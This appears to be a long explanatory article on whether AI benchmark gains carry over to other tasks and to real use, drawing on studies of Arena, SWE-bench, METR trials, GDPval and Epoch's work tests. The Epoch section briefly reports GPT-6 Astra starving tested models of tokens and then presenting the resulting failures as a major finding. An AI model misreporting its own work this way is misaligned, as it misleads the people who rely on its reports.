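Arena publishes its ranks for free and sells more detailed results through AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), customers get an assessment of their models from Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback so they can check the numbers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Because customers pay for what they use, a full year of revenue at that rate isn't guaranteed. Arena has also raised $250 million from investors.

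Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks the companies that pay it. Neither article reports any sign that Arena favours its customers, and the ranks come from users' votes. A more likely problem is that customers learn more than their rivals about what voters want. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data greatly improved a model's results on Arena-style prompts, and companies already had unequal access to that data before the paid service began. Arena also earns more when customers buy more evaluations. If customers use these evaluations to choose among many versions of a model, Arena profits from the kind of selection that inflates ranks.

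Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web quotes Arena on the conflict. In 2025, Arena defended private testing by saying that any provider could use it to find its best models. That comes closest to an answer, but it doesn't address what happens when some developers pay for more detailed feedback than others get.

Arena's steady supply of new prompts provides some protection against overfitting, because a customer can't memorise the prompts in advance. But voters' tastes change more slowly than their prompts, so a customer can still train a model to suit those tastes. Arena could reduce the problem by publishing a list of its customers and what each one bought. It could also publish a second ranking based only on voters whose feedback it never sells, which would show whether paying customers' models do better with the voters whose feedback they have studied.

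## How to test whether a gain carries over to other tasks

A held-out set shows whether a model has improved on new questions of the kind it trained for, but not whether it has become better or worse at anything else. Suppose the insurer trains a model on claims letters and the model's summaries improve. Staff also use the model to answer customers' emails. Those answers may have improved too, because the model has learned more insurance terms, or got worse, because it summarises every email instead of replying to it.

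### Compare the model with its earlier self

To find out, the insurer can keep a copy of the model from before the training and run both versions on other tasks. For each task, it calculates

Δ = score after training − score before training

The gain has carried over if Δ is positive on a task that the training didn't target. Comparing the trained model with a rival's model wouldn't show whether the gain carried over, because the two would differ in many ways besides this training.

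The other tasks should vary in how closely they resemble the trained task. Summaries of medical reports are close to it, emails are further away, and arithmetic is further still. A third copy of the model, trained for just as long on general examples, can serve as a control, as in the experiments on targeted practice. Someone should also read a sample of the failures, because a model can fail by giving the right answer in the wrong format.

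### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

In August 2026, researchers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, ran a test of this kind on seven public models (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). Other developers had made each model by further training one of three Qwen models from Alibaba on records of AI agents fixing software issues. They were aiming for high scores on SWE-bench Verified, which was still the usual coding benchmark despite its faulty tests.

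The researchers built three new tests from the code of Django, the web framework. All three concern methods, which are short named blocks of code.

- In method generation, the model gets a description of a missing method and the rest of the file, and writes the method.
- In method completion, it gets the file up to the middle of a method and writes the other half.
- In program repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the resulting error messages, and has to find and fix the method.

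Each test has 359 methods, and an answer counts only if it passes all of Django's own checks for that method. The models also tried 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

Django was a good place to look for transfer because it supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Shibaev and colleagues chose a version from the major release that appears most often in the benchmark. If training had made the models better programmers in general, they should have improved at other work on this code. The code dates from April 2022, so the models may well have seen it, but that would help a trained model and its base model alike.

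The table shows the change in points from each base model.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
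| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. In 28 comparisons on the other tests, scores fell in 18 and rose in ten. Many of these changes are too small to mean much, since Shibaev and colleagues ran each test only once. If a trained model and its base model get different results on 15% of about 350 questions, luck in the choice of questions can easily move the score by 4 points. Thirteen of the changes are larger than 4 points, and 11 of those are declines.

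Six of the ten gains were in method generation, where every model but one improved a little. These gains may reflect weak transfer, but four of the six models share a base model. If that base model happened to do badly on these 359 methods, all four would look better than they are.

### Format, tools and the limits of the study

Some of the declines come from formatting errors, which have little to do with programming skill. On method generation, SWE-agent-LM-7B put extra tags around 113 answers to problems its base model had solved, and the grader couldn't run them. Another 54 answers had the wrong indentation. Across all seven models and the three Django tests, format errors explain about 47% of the cases in which a base model passed and its trained version failed, and mistakes in the code itself explain the rest.

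The models also had to work without tools, although they had been trained to work as agents. In an appendix, Shibaev and colleagues repeated method generation with an agent's tools and a ten-step limit.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

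With tools, both trained models beat their base models by a wide margin on a task they hadn't trained for. This transfer suggests that much of the gain on SWE-bench was skill at working as an agent. The base models scored only 1.8% and 7.0% on SWE-bench, so they had plenty to learn about using tools. With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5% on the untrained task, about the same as its base model without tools. The researchers conclude that some tasks are better done without an agent. That is reasonable for a single method in a known file, but a developer who needs an agent would still be much better off with the trained model.

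Shibaev and colleagues also trained two of the Qwen models separately on each of the three Django tasks, using about 3,200 examples per task. All six trained models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. Their scores on the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. The clearest exception was repair training, which raised method generation scores by 5.0 points in the larger model and 2.8 in the smaller one, perhaps because both tasks require a whole method as the answer.

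These results are good evidence that narrow training can leave related skills unchanged or make them worse. But the study covered only open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers used one standard training recipe without looking for a better one. They also didn't test training on many tasks at once, which is how developers train large commercial models.

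### Training on Arena prompts

The team that audited Arena in 2025 ran a similar experiment on chat. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. The rest of the data was a general mix that included instructions, mathematics, code and several languages. Each copy answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which come from difficult requests on Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

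| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the test of college-level questions, fell slightly. Arena data may help partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts the team received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

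Arena correctly objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show that a model would gain as much on Arena. Arena-Hard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do, but that agreement was measured across models in general. A model trained on Arena prompts might do better with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters.

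The evidence that the gain didn't carry over is also weak. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a short round of training on chats is unlikely to change much. Testing the model on requests from people who had never used Arena would have better shown whether it had become more helpful or had only adapted to Arena's visitors.

### New photographs, nearly the same order

Older evidence from image recognition is more encouraging. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, and many suspected that the high scores reflected familiarity with those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the steps used to create the original test. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid people to check the labels, and kept 10,000 images.

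Every model did worse on the new images, by about 10 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that led by 10 points on the old images should lead by about 11 on the new ones. If later models had gained by fitting the old images, their leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, and they recovered almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest of the new candidates.

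The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The former leader lost first place to a model that had been 0.4 points behind, while the models several points lower stayed where they were.

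This was an easy kind of transfer, since the task was the same and only the test photographs were new. The ImageNet models were also all trained on the same photographs. Language models are trained on very different data, because each developer chooses its own, and few developers disclose what they use.

### Giving every model the same practice

If unequal preparation causes benchmarks to disagree, equal preparation should make them agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They ranked the unmodified models on each benchmark, then trained every model on examples from that benchmark's training set and ranked them again. This required 1,464 trained models.

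They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of models is scored from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average score across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The score for the two mathematics benchmarks was only slightly above average before the training, at 0.55, and rose to 0.84 after it.

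For base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the extra training did not create the agreement by making the models more alike. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before any extra training. Ranking the models by this measure gave an average τ of 0.78 with their later benchmark rankings, so the shared order was already there. For models that had been through instruction training, the average τ was only 0.51.

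*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to give models the same practice before comparing them, without a training set. Each model practises on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, where it is rewarded for answers that match the majority of its own attempts. Wang and Heckel tested this on a Qwen mathematics model and on versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. In published scores, these versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost vanished.

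Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. The practice may instead have taught the original model the same skill, in which case the earlier gains were real but easy to obtain. Either way, a 27-point lead was a poor guide to which model would be better after some practice. Versions trained on the answers of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, however, kept an advantage, so some training gains last.

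Equal practice could also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarks as a game between developers who can train for the test. Under current rules, the game has no stable outcome because at least one developer always wants to change its choice. If the evaluator tunes every model before testing, the game has exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks the models by their underlying quality.

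Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It can't always be applied, because many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some companies don't let outsiders train their models. It also measures what a model could do after further training, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents. A company that will use a model as sold needs the model's ordinary score.

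### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a general ability to explain it. Scores on AI benchmarks show the same pattern. To measure it, researchers often use principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among models. If K tests, all on the same scale, correlate with one another at r, the best sum captures a share of

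(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests that correlate at 0.875 give 90%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a share of 90% for 19 models on five well-known tests, compared with the 40–60% typical in people. He cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that found 66%. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor in the Hugging Face leaderboard. Epoch AI found about half in the more varied data behind its capabilities index. Zhang and colleagues found 70% before their extra training and 86% after it. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different tests and the formula depends on the number of tests.

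A strong general factor can still be useless for choosing between two similar models. Suppose we test two old models and two new ones on mathematics and writing.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 30 | 40 |
| Old model B | 40 | 30 |
| New model C | 80 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 80 |

The two tests correlate at 0.92, and one factor captures 96% of the variation, but almost all of the correlation comes from the gap between the generations. Within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing.

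Krakauer warns that real data have this problem, because early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. When he divided the models by period, the factor's share on four tests fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, so the fall could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, and it includes the same warning about models released far apart in time.

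The factor also accounts for scores on some kinds of test better than others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as two tests of the same capability did. But tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly. A common test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. A high general score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a good score on one safety test may not carry over to another.

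### Why scores rise together

A general factor doesn't imply that training for one test will raise scores on the others. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic, but learning more words won't improve their arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it improves them at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay for all of them. Both worlds would produce much the same table of scores. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second factor, which separates Claude models from the rest. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but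 relatively poor at vision and mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known focus.

Training experiments are better evidence, because they change one thing and measure what happens to the rest. The Django study fits the contingent picture, at least for narrow training late in a model's development. Early, broad training seems to fit the deep picture better. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power in that stage scored higher on the general factor. Both pictures can be true, since a developer can raise a model's general level with broad training and then add particular skills one at a time.

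### Which leads carry over

This would explain why a new generation of models usually keeps its lead on unfamiliar tests, while a gain aimed at one benchmark often doesn't carry over. When Shibaev and colleagues tried commercial models on their Django tests, GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4.1 on all three, by 8, 13 and 18 points. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, beating Gemini 2.5 Pro on generation and completion but scoring 7 points lower on repair.

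Small leads are much less reliable. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) used November 2026 scores on the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. It paired leading models that were released since the start of October and ranked within three places of each other. The order on eight of the tests matched the order on the ninth about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The typical gap on the ninth test was 6.5 points, so these weren't just near-ties.

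Part of the disagreement is noise. Lin and Lin also looked at pairs of top models that differed by one correct response out of 180 on a set of mathematics competitions. On a second set of responses to the same questions, the order reversed in eight of 32 pairs. Since a lead that small can disappear on a rerun of the same test, there is no reason to expect it to carry over to a different one.

*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, shows the same pattern. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, but one model fell from second to fifth because several scores in the middle were almost equal. Arena's text leaderboard, which wasn't designed for this, put only 60% of pairs of models in the same order as the real cases. Ranking the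 models by price did slightly better, at 67%.

### Matching the evaluation to the model

Shibaev and colleagues recommend different evaluations for different purposes.

| Purpose | Recommended evaluation |
|---|---|
| Judging a leading general model | Open-ended trials and careful studies with people |
| Judging a small model or a new training method | A suite of varied tasks |
| Tuning a model for one narrow job | Trials by people on that job |
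| Quick checks during development | A single benchmark |

In one open-ended trial, Anthropic's Project Vend, a model ran a small shop and had to deal with events nobody had planned. Another proposed trial is a programming contest in which teams are randomly assigned an AI assistant. Such trials can reveal weaknesses that no test designer thought of, but they are expensive and hard to repeat, so they will rarely distinguish between two models of similar ability.

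The advice on small models follows most directly from the Django results. Several of the seven models looked much better on SWE-bench, but a few hundred questions of another kind were enough to show where they had become worse. A suite still needs a sensible list of skills to cover. Shibaev and colleagues drafted one for programming, from design to security, but they based it on a discussion between two of them and ask others not to use it yet.

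They also answer the objection that the field corrects itself, as it did when LiveCodeBench addressed the leaks in an older coding test. They note that researchers raised concerns about leaks and weak tests in SWE-bench in 2024, but it was still the most popular benchmark of its kind two years later.

A suite of public benchmarks would be of little use to the insurer, because its staff need the model for only two jobs. It would only need claims handlers to grade both versions' output on new letters and emails, without knowing which version produced it. If the summaries improve and the emails get worse, the insurer can keep the old version for emails.

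## How to test whether a gain carries over to real use

Even if a model improves on many different tests, its users may not benefit. The insurer's claims handlers could prefer the new model's summaries and still spend as long on each claim, because they check every summary against the letter.

Some tests of whether a gain carries over match real use much more closely than others. The cheapest is to run an ordinary benchmark inside the product people use. Asking experts to grade finished work comes closer to real use. The most direct evidence comes from trials that measure how fast or how well people work with and without a model, but these take so long that the models are usually out of date when the results appear.

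### The same test in the product

Most benchmark scores come from a model's API, the connection that lets other programs send it requests, but most people use a chat product, which adds hidden instructions and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions through both the API and the chat product to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used 858 questions from six general benchmarks and smaller samples from tests of social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They asked each question five times, always in a new chat with memory turned off.

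All seven systems scored lower in the chat product. The gap averaged 3.4 points, with a standard error of 1.1, and ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is about the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The largest gap on a single test was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on sycophancy. The 858 general questions were selected from 28,659 for being especially informative, so the gap on the full benchmarks may differ.

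The order of the models could change too.

| Test | Model | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Common-sense reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Common-sense reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

The rank correlation between the API and the chat product averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. Differences of a point or two on a nearly solved test are therefore weak evidence of which chat product is better, while large differences do carry over.

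Wang and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the accuracy gap between the API and the chat products. Adding published versions of the products' hidden instructions to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as the products' answers, but barely reduced the gap. Changing the sampling settings didn't help either. The companies don't reveal exactly which model each chat product uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. The researchers also turned off web search where they could, and a user who leaves it on may get better answers to factual questions. A buyer should therefore test the product its staff will use, with the same settings.

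### Patches that a maintainer would accept

SWE-bench gives a model credit when its patch passes the tests. A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

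The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing which patches were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before it.

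| Measure | Average for the five models |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 23% |
| Accepted, divided by 0.68 | 33% |

METR's published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is clearly real, but 24 points is a rough estimate of its size.

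Some rejected patches had untidy code, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models. A human developer would normally revise a rejected patch, but the models had only one attempt. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could close much of it.

METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that had failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified found far more tests that reject correct patches, so METR's assumption probably makes the models look a little worse than they were.

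Higher benchmark scores still went with higher acceptance. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

### Experts grading finished work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The tasks include writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

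The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 the following April. It gave no result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026. A score of 84.9% doesn't mean a model can do 84.9% of these jobs, because each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what a client wants. A loss also counts the same whether the model's answer contains a clumsy sentence or a ruinous mistake.

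Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. When it launched in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that in a July update GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%. By contrast, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on the other test. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of work, since three-dimensional models and edited videos are harder for a language model to produce than memos.

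The kinds of work a benchmark covers can also change how models rank. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. That result would be of little use to a property company, even if the benchmark measures the leading models well.

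### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, whose index combines dozens of benchmarks, has also tested models on its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and data-centre research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

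*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when staff graded AI models' work against lists of requirements they would apply to a colleague, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. That is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as a major finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the mistake, but a manager who read only the report might not have.

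Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index.

| Round | Model | Epoch's index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
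| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In October, one model led the index by three points, but the grades showed no difference. In November, the models nearly tied on the index, but their grades differed widely. The index would therefore have been little help to an organisation with similar work in choosing between the two leading models.

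The tasks come from one small research group, and there are so few that two or three results can change the average a lot. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. The finding that no model passed any task applies only to the tasks that remained, so it doesn't show that the models couldn't take over any work at Epoch. Two Claude models also performed at the level of an outside contractor when analysing a data centre, which may be good enough for a company that would otherwise hire a contractor.

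### Developers with and without AI

A grader can judge a model's work without knowing whether it saves anyone time. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saved developers time. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks such as bug fixes and new features. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

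Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The leading models of early 2025 solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR thinks the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown slightly less surprising, because developers have to check and rework patches that already pass the tests. But the trial was small, and its developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average. Someone new to a project might gain more from a model that can explain unfamiliar code.

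METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The results it published in February 2026 covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning in the second trial (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New in the second trial (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

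Both results in the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR believes the real time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial missed much of the benefit. METR therefore decided to change the trial's design.

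The two trials suggest that AI tools became more helpful to experienced developers during 2025, but they don't reliably measure by how much. They also don't cover the models of late 2026, which can do far more without help.

### People asking about medical cases

A medical trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, compared models working alone with people using the same models. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

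| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than people who used a search engine or another source of their choice. Models tested alone received the full case description, but participants often left out important details when they typed a question, and they didn't always pick the right condition from the model's suggestions. A model that could identify every disease in the test could still fail here if its replies didn't prompt the user to say where the pain was.

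Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. Having one model play the user while another answers may therefore save money but miss problems that real users would have.

All three models date from 2024, and the participants were reading about symptoms rather than feeling them. A frightened patient might describe the problem in more or less detail. Newer models may also be better at asking questions, but a higher score on medical exams wouldn't show this, so someone would have to repeat the trial with people.

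### Usefulness as a change in a person

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluations of generative AI should measure results like these instead of the quality of a model's output. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good scores did not translate into usefulness, and they attribute this to three faults in how people evaluate AI.

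Sometimes the test measures a poor substitute for what matters, as when a health programme used the cost of patients' past care to stand in for medical need. Sometimes the evaluation ends too soon, as when a chatbot helps students finish an exercise but nobody checks what they can do without it a month later. An average can also hide groups for whom the system works badly. The health programme, for example, enrolled too few Black patients.

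A set of cases chosen to illustrate a gap can't show how common the gap is. The 28 failures could have come from 30 deployments or 30,000. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to sample deployments before knowing how they had turned out. The paper's abstract also gives the number of cases as 28, while a later section gives it as 25. Some of the systems aren't generative AI. One is a hospital alarm that missed 67% of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after doing well in its developer's tests. That failure is a good reason to be cautious about developers' tests, but it is weak evidence about chatbots.

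The more useful part of the paper is its definition of utility as the change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before

Here C is a list of measures, such as speed, accuracy and skill without help, of someone's ability to reach a goal in a particular setting. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow C_before to be either the person's current performance without the tool, to measure how much it helps right now, or their performance before they ever used it, to measure lasting change.

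These choices can give opposite answers. Suppose a claims handler looks for mistakes in summaries.

| When | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|
| Before using the model | 90% |
| Six months later, with the model | 95% |
| Six months later, without the model | 84% |

The handler now catches 11 points more with the model than without it. But the handler's unaided performance has fallen by six points since the model arrived, so the real improvement is only five. The lost skill makes the model look more helpful because the handler depends on it more. The insurer may accept this if the model is always available, but should know about the lost skill before an outage.

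The difference between the two test results doesn't by itself show that the model caused the change. The letters may have become harder over the six months, or the handler may have been careless on the day of the second test. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe utility as a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, and estimating that requires comparing the handler with similar people who didn't use it.

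The proposal also keeps the measures and groups separate for as long as possible. In its hypothetical example, a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor advertises a benchmark score of 89% and says tickets close 32% faster. The company would first list whom the assistant affects, from junior engineers to the people who use the finished software, and decide what would count as success for each group. It would then work out how the assistant might change their work and measure the results over time. This seems sensible, but a hypothetical example can't show that companies that follow the procedure choose better tools. Someone still has to decide whether to buy, and the weight they give each group matters as much as it does on a leaderboard.

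Reiter similarly argues for measuring how a deployed system changes an organisation's performance indicators, using randomised trials or before-and-after comparisons. He writes that such studies are "incredibly rare" in language research, perhaps because they take much more time, money and planning than a benchmark.

### When scores do predict use

Large differences in benchmark scores often match differences in use. In Epoch's October round, open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even on well-defined tasks that the leading closed models did fairly well. The best open-weight model was also six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold, while scores on ordinary benchmarks also rose. Two measures that both improve over time will correlate even if they are otherwise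 unrelated, but this is probably not pure coincidence.

Scores can also predict what people prefer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the results of Llama 2 Chat models on 160 benchmarks with ratings of the models' conversations by more than 2,000 people. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. But the study had only four models, which were different sizes from the same family, and almost any test of ability would rank those correctly.

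A benchmark that predicts preferences badly may still contain useful questions. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to find them by changing how much each question counts. They used the answers of more than 4,300 open models to 21,065 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A model's score s is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. For each pair in which model i should rank above model j, the method adds a penalty of

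log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The penalty is 0.13 if i leads by 2, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if i trails by 2. A computer then looks for the weights with the smallest total penalty, which gives more weight to questions on which the preferred models do better.

The researchers learned the weights from small and medium-sized models, then tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation with the target order.

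| Target | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first judge | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, second judge | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, first judge | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, second judge | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

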